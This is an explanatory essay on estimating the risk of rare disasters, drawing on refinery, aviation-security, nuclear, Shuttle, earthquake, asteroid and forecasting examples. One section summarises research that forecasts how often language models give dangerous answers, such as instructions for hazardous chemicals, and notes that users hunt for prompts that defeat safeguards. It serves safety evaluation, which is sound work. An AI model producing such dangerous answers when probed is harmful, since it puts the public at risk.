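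On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a processing unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud that exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. BP then commissioned a panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at its US refineries. In 2007 the panel concluded that BP had mistaken improving personal-injury rates for a sign that process safety (the prevention of leaks, fires and explosions) was acceptable. Injury rates mostly reflect falls, cuts and strains, so they are a poor measure of process safety.

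Earlier releases from the same stack were more relevant precursors. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, found that the stack had released flammable material several times in the previous decade. In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, published Recommended Practice 754, a standard for counting such events. It has four tiers of indicators. Tier 1 covers the more serious releases of hazardous material and Tier 2 the less serious ones. Tier 3 covers occasions when a plant exceeded safe limits or had to rely on its safety systems, and Tier 4 covers routine work such as inspections and training.

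The standard keeps Heinrich's pyramid but limits it to events that can lead to a release. A link between the tiers is therefore more plausible, though a company still has to check whether sites with fewer Tier 3 events later have fewer releases. Tiers 1 and 2 have common definitions, so outsiders can compare companies. Sites choose many of their own measures for the lower tiers, which give earlier warning but are harder to compare.

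### More danger or more reports

A rise in reported near misses can mean that a system has become more dangerous or that people are noticing and reporting more of them. Emergency generators were involved in 16 of the NRC's precursors in the three years to 2024, matching the record set in 1990–1992. The generators may be deteriorating, or tests and inspections may be finding more of their faults.

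Changes in the scoring rules can have the same effect. The NRC began to include earthquakes in its scores for all broken equipment in 2018 and high winds in 2020, so a fault that once scored just under one in a million might now score just over. Analysts can correct for this by rescoring old events under the new rules. Changes in people's willingness to report are harder to correct for.

To encourage people to report safety problems, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots, controllers and other aviation workers since 1976, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. This produces far more information about hazards than punishing people for what they disclose. But because the reports are voluntary, NASA warns against using their number to measure how often something happens.

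Airlines can compare pilots' reports with flight recorders, which log hard landings and unstable approaches whether or not anyone reports them. If the recorded number stays the same while reports double, pilots are probably reporting a larger share of these events. A rise confined to minor faults is also more likely to come from better reporting, because staff can easily leave out a minor fault but would struggle to hide an emergency shutdown.

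Two incomplete sources can be combined to estimate the total number of faults. Suppose staff report 60 faults in a year, inspectors independently find 50, and 30 appear on both lists. Staff reported 30 of the inspectors' 50, or 60 per cent, so their 60 reports suggest a total of about 100 faults. If staff reports later rise to 80 and the same comparison shows that staff now report 80 per cent of faults, the estimated total is still about 100. The method underestimates the total if both groups tend to miss the same obscure faults.

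Targets create another incentive to keep the count down. NRC once aimed for no more than one significant precursor a year, and tightened this to zero for fiscal years 2005 and 2006. Because the agency calculated the scores used to judge its own performance, it had a reason to prefer a score just below one in 1,000 to one just above. NRC publishes its detailed analyses, which makes this kind of bias easier for outsiders to find.

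### Testing defences on purpose

Near misses happen at random, and a defence that is seldom needed may go years without one, but testers can create the situation it is meant to handle. In 2015 undercover teams from the Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, tried to carry fake weapons and explosives through airport checkpoints. They succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts, according to officials cited by ABC News (Common Dreams, 2015). In one test the metal detector sounded, but the screener who then patted down the agent missed a fake explosive taped to his back.

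The government has never published the failure rate. Roth (2015), the department's inspector general, told a House committee in his testimony, *TSA*, that auditors with no special knowledge or training ran the tests at eight airports of different sizes. They found failures in equipment, procedures and staff performance, with consistent results at every airport. If the leaked figure of 67 failures in 70 tests is right, it is compatible with a true failure rate between about 88 and 99 per cent, allowing for chance.

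The tests measure how often screeners detect the items the auditors carried, in the hiding places the auditors chose. They do not measure how likely anyone is to attempt an attack, or what share of real attackers would succeed, since trained attackers might do better than the auditors and nervous amateurs might do worse. While screeners were apparently missing most test weapons, no one who had passed through a US checkpoint successfully bombed or hijacked an airliner, so the screeners' ability to find weapons cannot fully explain the absence of successful attacks.

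A test measures progress best when it is repeated. In 2014 the inspector general's office tested the screening of checked baggage and found no improvement since its 2009 report, although the government had invested more than $550 million in the meantime.

The checkpoint results may have improved slightly. *TSA Fails Deplorably in Latest Undercover Airport Security Tests*, published by Security Sales & Integration, reports that after another round of tests in 2017, ABC News asked a source whether the failure rate was 80 per cent and was told it was "in the ballpark". IFSEC Global called this a dramatic improvement on the 95 per cent of two years earlier. If the 2017 round also had about 70 tests, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. But the number of tests and the methods of concealment are not public, and easier tests would also have lowered the failure rate. TSA's own tests cannot show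 whether screening improved either, because GAO (2019) reports that TSA had found deficiencies in its covert-testing process in 2015, and GAO again had to omit the results from its public report.

Detailed test results are kept secret because attackers could use them to choose weapons, but secrecy can also keep the results from people who need them. A later round of tests raised serious concerns, including whether scanners can detect threats hidden in shoes, which TSA has let passengers keep on since 2025. According to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, the department restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them in TSA's leadership. In March 2026 the inspector general wrote that he had received no evidence that anyone had carried out his recommendations, although the former secretary of homeland security had testified that all of them were complete.

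### Defences that fail together

No single defence is perfect, so designers use several and hope that no attacker or accident gets past them all. If each of three defences misses one threat in five, and their failures are independent, only one threat in 125 will get past all three. Arguments for layered security often use this calculation, but it can greatly understate the risk when the defences share a weakness.

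Suppose one in five methods of hiding a weapon defeats all three defences, and each defence catches all the rest. Each defence misses one weapon in five when tested separately, and all three together also miss one in five. An attacker who learns which methods work will get through every time. Separate tests cannot distinguish this case from one in which the defences fail independently, because each defence's miss rate is the same in both.

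Engineers call the failure of several defences from a single cause common-cause failure, and the NRC's precursor list has clear examples. In February 1983, two breakers at the Salem plant in New Jersey, either of which should have shut down the reactor automatically, failed to open because the same mechanism had jammed in each. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about three seconds later. Both breakers failed again three days after that event. At Kewaunee in Wisconsin in 1975, resin beads leaked into a water tank and clogged the strainers of the emergency feedwater pumps. The beads affected all three pumps, although two ran on electricity and one on steam.

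Analysts commonly allow for this by estimating what fraction of a component's failures would also disable its duplicate. If each breaker fails once in 1,000 attempts and failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million. If one failure in ten has a shared cause, both will fail together about once in 10,000, a hundred times as often. Removing the shared cause, for example by using two different designs, then helps much more than making each breaker more reliable.

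Testers can avoid assuming independence by testing all the defences together, as Roth's auditors did at the checkpoints. This works well for poor defences, but good ones fail so rarely that many tests are needed. By the rule of three, testers need 30,000 tests without a miss to show with 95 per cent confidence that a set of defences misses fewer than one threat in 10,000.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases so far

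Another approach is to measure how close each trial comes to failure and use the worst results to estimate how often something still worse will happen. Dutch engineers did this after the North Sea flood of 1953. They had to design sea defences for a water level expected about once in 10,000 years on the coast of central Holland, but their tide records covered no more than about a century. They drew on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that describes how the highest values in a sample tend to grow as the sample gets larger.

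Jones and colleagues' *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) applies the theory to AI systems that generate text. A developer might test a model on a few thousand prompts before releasing it to users who will send billions. Because the model's output is partly random, a prompt that produced a harmless answer in the test might still have a one in a million chance of producing a dangerous one. The researchers call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability, and they can calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to words or estimate it by running the same prompt many times. It is useful even when no dangerous answer has appeared, just as the height of a tide is when no flood has occurred.

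Their method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed a given score should fall in a straight line as the score rises. The researchers fit this line to the highest scores in their test, then extend it to the number of prompts they expect after release to forecast the highest elicitation probability among those prompts.

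If the line is straight, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks −ln p for the worst prompt by the same proportion. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a one in 100 million chance of producing the dangerous answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a one in a million chance. The exponent, which is proportional to −ln p, has shrunk by a quarter, from eight to six. Three more tenfold increases would shrink it to about 2.5, so the worst of a million prompts would have about a one in 340 chance.

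Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for behaviours such as giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals. The forecasts covered up to about 1,000 times as many prompts as the researchers used to make them. Most forecasts of the highest probability that any single prompt would produce the behaviour were within a factor of ten of the measured value. That is accurate enough for a developer to see that a behaviour absent from testing is likely to appear in use, but too rough to certify that a risk is below a precise limit.

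The forecast assumes that the highest scores in the test already lie on the straight part of the curve. It is also sensitive to small errors in the curve's slope. In the example above, if the exponent shrank by 20 per cent instead of 25 with each further tenfold increase, the forecast for a million prompts would be about one in 1,200. If it shrank by 30 per cent, the forecast would be about one in 110. Jones and colleagues did not estimate the uncertainty of their forecasts. They list this as future work, along with checking the fit and whether the test prompts represent the tail.

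Prompts after release may also differ from those in the test. Jones and colleagues hope that past use will often be a good guide, but people who want a dangerous answer will search for prompts that produce it, and a random sample may contain nothing similar. Developers can search for such prompts themselves, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exist. The researchers also suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during use and updating the forecast as it rises. This could give warning before a dangerous answer appears if the probability rises gradually, but a user who finds a reliable way around the model's safeguards could raise it from almost zero to almost one with a single prompt.

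## Risk calculated from models and inventories

Engineers can calculate how often to expect a disaster even when there has never been a near miss. In probabilistic risk assessment, they list the ways an accident could begin, trace what could happen next, and multiply the probabilities along each path.

### A small event tree

Suppose a reactor loses outside power once every 20 years on average. Its emergency generators should then start. If they don't, a steam-driven pump should keep the core cool until power returns. The generators fail one time in 200, and the pump one time in 50. An event tree branches on whether the generators start and, if they don't, on whether the pump works, which gives three paths.

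| After the loss of outside power | Calculation | Frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Generators start | 0.05 × 0.995 | about 1 in 20 |
| Generators fail, pump works | 0.05 × 0.005 × 0.98 | about 1 in 4,100 |
| Generators and pump both fail, core is damaged | 0.05 × 0.005 × 0.02 | 1 in 200,000 |

A full assessment repeats this for burst pipes, fires, earthquakes and other initiating events, then adds up all the paths that end in core damage.

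Lévêque (2013) explains in *The risk of a major nuclear accident* that each probability in the tree is conditional on what has already gone wrong. If the pump's controls run on batteries that the generators normally charge, for example, the pump is more likely to fail when the generators have failed. If it then fails one time in five rather than one in 50, core damage becomes ten times as frequent, at one in 20,000 per year.

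The one-in-200 figure for the generators comes from a fault tree, which traces a failure back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. If each of two generators fails to start one time in 20, both will fail by coincidence about once in 400 attempts. If contaminated fuel also disables both once in 400 attempts, the total is about one in 200. Bell Labs developed fault trees in 1962 for the US ballistic missile programme.

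### The Reactor Safety Study

Before fault trees reached the nuclear industry, its accident estimates differed enormously. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes two that the US Atomic Energy Commission obtained in the 1960s. One, based on the limited operating data, put the chance of a major accident at no more than one in 500 years of operation. The other, based on a mix of judgement and failure data, put it between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion per reactor-year. The commission's regulatory staff considered the estimates useless.

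In 1972 the commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to do better. His Reactor Safety Study employed nearly 60 experts and appeared in 1975. The NRC, which had taken over regulation by then, announced that someone living near a nuclear plant had a one-in-five-billion chance per year of fatal injury in a reactor accident.

After complaints from Congress, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it believed the margins of error were far too narrow. The data were often thin, the analysts could not quantify common-cause failures, and some of the statistics were questionable. In January 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and declared the estimate of overall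 risk unreliable (NRC, 1979).

Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* defended the Reactor Safety Study as pessimistic, estimating that its average was most likely 12 times too high. But it also found that the study's error bars were 13 times too small.

The Three Mile Island accident happened two months after the NRC's statement. Rasmussen's team had drawn attention to both main factors in the accident, small losses of coolant and operator error, which earlier safety work had largely neglected. Nobody could rely on the study's estimate of total risk, but Wellock credits the study with identifying weaknesses that led to the accident and says this restored its reputation.

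### Predicted and observed core melts

In March 2011 a tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima in Japan. Risk assessments had typically predicted one core melt in every 10,000 to 100,000 reactor-years. Lévêque counts 11 partial or total core melts in 14,400 reactor-years, or one in about 1,300.

Other counts are lower. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) leaves out experimental reactors and includes only accidents that melted a significant amount of fuel, which gives eight in 15,247 reactor-years, or six if Fukushima is counted as one accident. The World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors* lists only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima as significant accidents in more than 18,500 reactor-years. The IAEA publishes no list that would resolve these differences, so Rose and Sweeting (2016) used data from the Guardian newspaper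 and an energy researcher, and estimated one core melt in 3,704 reactor-years.

Whether the less optimistic predictions fit the record depends on which accidents are counted. At one accident per 10,000 reactor-years, the chance of three or more accidents in 18,500 reactor-years is 28 per cent, so the industry association's count fits that prediction. The chance of six or more in Raju's 15,247 reactor-years is only about 0.5 per cent. At one per 100,000, even the association's three accidents would have about a one in 1,000 chance, so the more optimistic predictions were almost certainly wrong as an average for the reactors that have run.

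Raju prefers to count Fukushima as three accidents because each reactor also contributes its own years of operation, which is reasonable for estimating how often a reactor melts. But Fukushima should count once in the test, because the Poisson formula assumes that accidents are independent and a single wave struck all three reactors. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, also reject the assumption of independence. Under their alternative model, the accident raised the estimated risk of a core melt somewhere in the world during the next year tenfold, although the reactors themselves had not become ten times as dangerous.

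All these counts pool reactors of different designs and ages. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reviews nuclear accident statistics and discusses two objections to pooling: some experts regard every reactor as unique, and the industry has made improvements after each accident, so old accidents may be a poor guide to present risk. It nevertheless reports that statistical studies have almost always found that risk assessments underestimate accidents.

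Rose and Sweeting looked for signs that the industry had learned from accidents and found little or no effect, depending on the data. However, even a large improvement is hard to detect with so few accidents. Five of the six accidents on Raju's list happened in roughly the first 5,000 reactor-years, up to 1989, and only Fukushima happened in the 10,000 that followed. If the risk had been constant, the chance of a split this uneven would have been less than 2 per cent, although ending the first period just after an accident exaggerates the contrast. The decline in serious precursors at US plants also suggests real improvement.

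Raju goes further and argues that the record rules out manufacturers' figures for new designs. The French company Areva, for example, calculated about seven core-damage accidents per ten million reactor-years for its EPR reactor. If every reactor in history had been that safe, the expected number of accidents so far would be about 0.01. Raju assumes that safety has improved at most fiftyfold since the early commercial reactors. His argument depends heavily on that assumption, because Areva's figure is more than 700 times lower than the average rate he observed. The accidents of older reactors are good evidence against the method that produced such figures, but they aren't a direct measure of a new design's safety.

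The most likely reason for the gap between prediction and experience is that analysts left out some of the ways a disaster could happen. The first assessments covered only faults that began inside the plant. The Fukushima plant was designed for a wave of 3.1 metres, but the tsunami was more than 10 metres high. The earthquake cut the plant off from the grid and the tsunami flooded its backup generators, leaving it without power for 11 days. According to Lévêque, assessments generally assumed that power would return within 24 hours.

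The tsunami was also a single cause of many failures, disabling 12 of the plant's 13 backup generators. Raju calculates that if each generator had a one in ten chance of failing in a year, independently of the others, the chance of 12 failing would be roughly one in 100 billion.

Analysts can give a range for their estimate, but the range usually covers only the paths to catastrophe they have listed. In 1990 the NRC put the core-melt frequency of the two Surry reactors in Virginia between one in 147,000 and one in 7,700 per year, with 90 per cent confidence. That range was based on expert judgement, and the experts could express doubt about a pump's failure rate more easily than about a sequence of events nobody had imagined.

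### The Space Shuttle

Optimistic figures do not always come from a model. Before the shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at one in 100,000 per flight, and engineers at closer to one in 100. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, pointed out this gap in an appendix to the commission's report. A NASA official later remembered the agency's estimate as one in 10,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*.

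NASA had resisted probabilistic risk assessment. Will Willoughby, its former head of reliability, said "Statistics don't count for anything" in IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989). NASA lost two shuttles in the programme's 135 flights. If the risk of losing a shuttle had been one in 100,000 per flight, the chance of two or more losses would have been less than one in a million, compared with about 39 per cent if the risk had been one in 100.

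Near the end of the shuttle programme, NASA calculated how dangerous the earlier flights had been. According to collectSPACE, the study put the chance of a catastrophic accident at one in nine on each of the first nine missions and one in ten on each of the next 16, the last of which ended in the loss of Challenger. If those estimates are right, NASA had only about a 7 per cent chance of completing the previous 24 missions without a loss. By the rule of three, those 24 successes could rule out only a risk above about one in eight, even though they looked reassuring.

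In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) found that the Shuttle's risk fell almost tenfold over the life of the programme, but not gradually as NASA gained experience. It barely fell over the first 25 flights, then dropped after major events such as the two accidents revealed what was causing most of it. It sometimes rose, for example when NASA gave up some safety margin for better performance.

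These figures come from a model that includes what NASA learned from both accidents, so their agreement with the accident record is not an independent test. An analyst in 1981 would have had to identify the same dangers before either accident. New rockets have failed more often on early flights than risk assessments predicted. Cross and Vesely explain in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that the assessments usually describe a mature vehicle, after testing and flight have exposed many of its early faults.

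### Measuring a change in risk

The NRC rejected the Reactor Safety Study's estimate of overall risk but still let its staff use the study's probabilities to compare alternative designs, provided they took account of the criticisms. Depending on the kind of error, a model that misestimates total risk can sometimes still estimate changes in risk correctly.

Suppose the plant in the earlier example installs a third generator, which cuts the chance of losing all emergency power from one in 200 to one in 1,000. The calculated frequency of core damage falls by 80 per cent, from five per million reactor-years to one. If outside power fails twice as often as the analyst assumed, the true figures are ten and two. The reduction is still 80 per cent, because the error doubles both figures, but the generator prevents eight accidents per million reactor-years rather than four.

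Omitting an accident path has the opposite effect. If the model leaves out floods that cause another 20 core-damage accidents per million reactor-years, and the new generator prevents none of them, the true total falls from 25 to 21. The generator still prevents four accidents, as the model predicted, but the risk falls by only 16 per cent. A safety programme can therefore greatly reduce the calculated risk while most of the actual risk remains.

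Errors about the part that changed do not cancel. If the third generator is in the same basement as the other two, a flood or fire could disable all three, and the calculated benefit may be far too large. Analysts also have to use the same model before and after the change, as Hamlin did for different points in the shuttle's history.

### Earthquakes, insurers and the Sendai targets

Some researchers want governments to use catastrophe models, which simulate tens of thousands of years of possible storms or earthquakes, to measure their progress against natural disasters. Insurers already use these models, having turned to them after Hurricane Andrew in 1992. Insurers first estimated the losses from Andrew at $3 billion to $4 billion, but they reached $16 billion and nine insurance companies went bankrupt, according to Significance (2015).

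A catastrophe model combines the hazard (how strong the shaking or wind is likely to be), the exposure (who and what is in the way) and the vulnerability (how much harm they would suffer). Suppose a city has a 0.2 per cent chance per year of severe shaking, and 100,000 people live in brick buildings where such an earthquake would kill 5 per cent of them. The expected toll is 5,000 × 0.002, or ten deaths per year. If half of these people move to buildings that are ten times safer, the expected toll falls to 5.5 deaths per year, and the city can record this progress without waiting for an earthquake.

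Haiti shows why counting deaths is a poor substitute for calculating risk. Mitchell, Guha-Sapir and colleagues (2014) point out in *Setting, measuring and monitoring targets for reducing disaster risk* that earthquakes killed fewer than ten people there from 1900 to 2009. A government judging earthquake safety by the death toll would have considered Haiti very safe until January 2010, when a single earthquake killed more than 220,000 people. The average since 1900 jumped from less than one death per decade to about 2,000 per year, although the danger had existed all along.

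Mitchell and colleagues proposed that by 2030 governments should halve disaster deaths relative to the population exposed and cut economic losses relative to GDP by 20 per cent. They wanted to track progress mainly with models, but suggested a simpler calculation for the many countries that lack a full catastrophe model, using hazard maps, counts of vulnerable buildings and, for floods and storms, the share of people who could escape if warned. They also wanted independent groups to help monitor progress, because international bodies could not check the grades governments had given themselves under the Hyogo agreement.

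UN member states meeting in Sendai, Japan, in March 2015 chose to measure progress by observed losses instead of modelled risk. The targets for deaths and for people affected compare 2020–2030 with 2005–2015, and another target calls for lower direct economic losses relative to global GDP by 2030. The baseline for deaths includes the Haiti earthquake. If no comparable disaster strikes in the later period, luck alone could make it appear that the world has made great progress.

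Robert Muir-Wood of RMS, a company that builds catastrophe models, called the targets a disappointment and argued that a decade is too short to establish a stable average for deaths, even worldwide. He was one of Mitchell's co-authors and his employer stood to gain from wider use of models, but the Haitian record supports his argument. Still, governments can compare observed deaths without first agreeing on a model, and these counts are more informative for floods and storms that strike every year.

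In 2015 Japan's cabinet set a goal of halving the modelled death toll from a hypothetical magnitude 7 earthquake under Tokyo, from 23,000, within ten years. Because the goal specified the earthquake, measuring progress did not require knowing how often one would occur, which no building programme could change. The plan relied on strengthening buildings and preventing fires with circuit breakers that would cut the power during a tremor. Muir-Wood later searched for progress reports and found that his original links no longer worked. He suspected that officials had quietly dropped the goal because they expected to miss it, but he offered no direct evidence.

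Muir-Wood also recommends that whenever a model improves, analysts run the new version on the old building records too, much as they can rescore old near misses under new rules. This works only if a city has kept accurate, dated records of its buildings.

### Counting asteroids

Researchers can list most of the large asteroids that could cause a disaster, as well as model the hazard. The US Congress told NASA to find 90 per cent of near-Earth objects at least one kilometre across by 2008. In 2005 it extended the task to 90 per cent of those larger than 140 metres by 2020.

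To judge progress towards these goals, astronomers must estimate how many asteroids remain undiscovered. They can compare a new survey with the catalogue, just as safety analysts compare inspectors' findings with staff reports. If 95 of the 100 large asteroids that a telescope detects are already listed, the catalogue may be about 95 per cent complete. The true figure is probably lower, because every survey is more likely to detect bright asteroids on easily observed orbits. Astronomers therefore also simulate a population with a realistic mix of sizes and orbits, and calculate what share of it past surveys would have found.

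NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874 known asteroids larger than one kilometre and estimates that 50 remain to be found, which makes the search about 95 per cent complete. For asteroids larger than 140 metres, it lists 11,373 and estimates that 14,000 remain, which makes that search about 45 per cent complete. In February 2026 NASA's planetary defence officer, Kelly Fast, said that about 40 per cent of some 25,000 had been found, according to The Washington Times (2026). The total is uncertain partly because astronomers usually infer an asteroid's size from its brightness, and a small pale asteroid can look as bright as a large dark one.

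Finding an asteroid lowers the estimated risk if its orbit shows that it will miss the Earth. Suppose that asteroids larger than one kilometre hit the Earth once in 500,000 years on average. With no catalogue, the chance of an impact in the next century would be one in 5,000. If astronomers have tracked 874 of 924 such asteroids and found that none will hit during that time, only the other 50 still pose a threat. If each of these is as likely to hit as the tracked asteroids were thought to be before they were tracked, the chance falls to about one in 92,000.

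The search has reduced uncertainty but not the physical danger, because it has not changed any asteroid's orbit. If one of the 874 had been on a collision course, finding it would have raised the estimated chance of an impact to nearly 100 per cent. The European Space Agency's list of objects that might hit the Earth contained 1,905 entries in February 2026, according to its *Newsletter February 2026* (2026). Further observations usually remove an object from such a list by narrowing down its orbit.

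Discovering an asteroid reduces the harm from an impact only if people can act on the warning, by evacuating the area or deflecting the asteroid. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small moon of an asteroid, and changed the moon's orbit. The test showed that deflection can work, but The Washington Times reports that no system is ready to use against a newly discovered threat.

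The remaining large asteroids may be harder to find than those already catalogued. *Defending Planet Earth* (National Academies, 2010) reports that in 2009 astronomers discovered one two to three kilometres across, orbiting the Sun in the opposite direction to the planets. Most comets that arrive from the outer solar system are also missing from the inventory, because they spend centuries too far away to see.

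Asteroids suit this method because large ones are limited in number, the population changes very slowly, and astronomers can often predict an orbit for a century from a few weeks or years of observations. Astronomers in different countries can also check one another's observations. Asteroids do not respond to being observed, whereas a government with a secret weapons programme might conceal it or change its plans when someone starts looking. A reactor does not respond to observation either, but nobody can scan it for undiscovered accident sequences and estimate how many remain.

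## Expert forecasts of catastrophe

When a danger has no accident record or event tree, a government can still ask experts how likely it is. Morgan (2014) argues in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* that such judgements can be a valuable addition to other evidence. Changes in these judgements might also seem to measure progress. If experts put the chance of human extinction this century at 6 per cent today and 3 per cent in five years, safety work might seem to have halved the risk.

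The fall could have other causes. One is that fewer years remain in the forecast period. Suppose a panel in 2022 gives a 20 per cent chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and thinks the danger is the same every year. If no catastrophe has happened by 2032, the same panel with the same beliefs should say just under 18 per cent. The experts may also have learned that the danger was never as large as they thought, which is good news but doesn't show that anyone reduced it.

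*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews surveys of when AI researchers expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match people at most mental work. The median answer moved from 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047 in one from 2023. The researchers may have been responding to real advances, but people have long tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, and the shift may reflect that tendency instead. The review leaves open which explanation is right. Different people may also have answered the two surveys.

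Changing how a question is asked can shift estimates of extinction risk far more than any plausible safety programme would. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2023) reports a survey of 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent. In a follow-up, the institute gave graduates from the same sample examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to one in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected the effect to be smaller among experts and practised forecasters.

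A fall in experts' estimates of the risk is more informative if the same people answer the same question about a period of fixed length and can explain what changed their minds. Even then, it shows only a change of opinion, unless there is reason to believe that their estimates rise and fall with the actual risk.

### Scoring forecasts of rare events

Researchers judge forecasters with a scoring rule, a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. A rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. A penalty equal to the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is one if the event happens and zero if not, is not proper. Someone who believes an event has a 1 per cent chance would expect a penalty of 0.0198 for forecasting 1 per cent and only 0.01 for forecasting zero.

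Two common scoring rules give forecasters the best expected score when they report the probability they believe. The Brier score is the square of the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. If the forecaster believes p and reports q, the expected logarithmic score is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which is highest when q equals p.

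A proper rule makes honesty pay, but it can take a very long time to separate good forecasters of rare events from bad ones. Suppose some kind of event really has a 1 per cent chance of happening each time. Alice always says 1 per cent and Ben always says 0.1 per cent. When the event happens, Alice gains a lot on Ben, because she gave it ten times the probability. The other 99 per cent of the time Ben gains slightly, because he gave "no" 99.9 per cent and she gave it 99. On average, Alice's lead grows with each question by

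0.01 × ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.014.

Her total lead is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the outcomes were under her forecasts than under his. A ratio of 20 requires a lead of ln 20, or about 3, which takes about 210 independent questions.

Even 210 questions will often be too few to show whether Alice or Ben is right. If the true rate is 1 per cent, as Alice says, they will contain about two events on average. She needs at least three for a likelihood ratio of 20 or more in her favour, and the chance of that is only about 35 per cent. There is a 12 per cent chance of no events, which would give a ratio of nearly seven to one in Ben's favour. If Ben is right and the true rate is 0.1 per cent, showing it to the same standard would take about 445 questions on average. The Brier score hardly distinguishes the two forecasters,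 since at a true rate of 1 per cent their expected scores differ by less than 1 per cent.

The question of whether humans will go extinct by 2100 gives researchers only one outcome to score, and nobody would be alive to score the forecasts if extinction occurred. Researchers could find 210 rare events by including coups and bank failures, but they would then be measuring skill at forecasting those events rather than extinction.

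### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to Bridget Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute. Superforecasters are people with a strong record in earlier forecasting contests, usually on questions that resolved within two years. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The institute paid participants for accurate forecasts, where it could check them, and for persuading others.

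For this tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000.

| Median probability by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

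The institute reported that, in percentage points, the groups differed most on AI and least on nuclear war. The ratios between their extinction estimates are almost the same, however, at about eight to one for AI and seven to one for nuclear war. Participants who gave high estimates for one danger also tended to give high estimates for the others, so some of the disagreement may come from a general outlook on risk rather than from knowledge of AI or nuclear weapons.

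Four months of argument barely changed either group's forecasts. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views because no result could soon prove them wrong. Those most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

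The format may also have contributed. In comments on the institute's announcement, one participant recalled that replies to a forecast often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning. Another doubted that comment threads could resolve such complicated disagreements. Commenters also pointed out that 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters, and that 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has a strong interest in existential risk. The experts' median is therefore a poor guide to what specialists in general believe.

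By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) shows that superforecasters and domain experts both underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6 per cent. Across that result and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent and experts 24.6 per cent. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

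Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat a formula that assumed nothing would change. Many questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur, and such a formula scores very well on those. It would also score very well on forecasts of nuclear war in every year before a war occurred. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat a formula that extended the existing trend.

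The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run estimates to trust. But it found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy scores and their estimates of the risks by 2100. A government therefore could not use the scores to choose between estimates of 6 per cent and 1 per cent for the risk of extinction.

### Predicting what other forecasters will say

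If nobody can check a forecast against the outcome, organisers can compare it with other forecasts. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide skilled forecasters into two teams and pay each person according to how close they come to the other team's median. Forecasters who expect the other team to research the question carefully should do the same, because the two teams are most likely to agree on the true answer.

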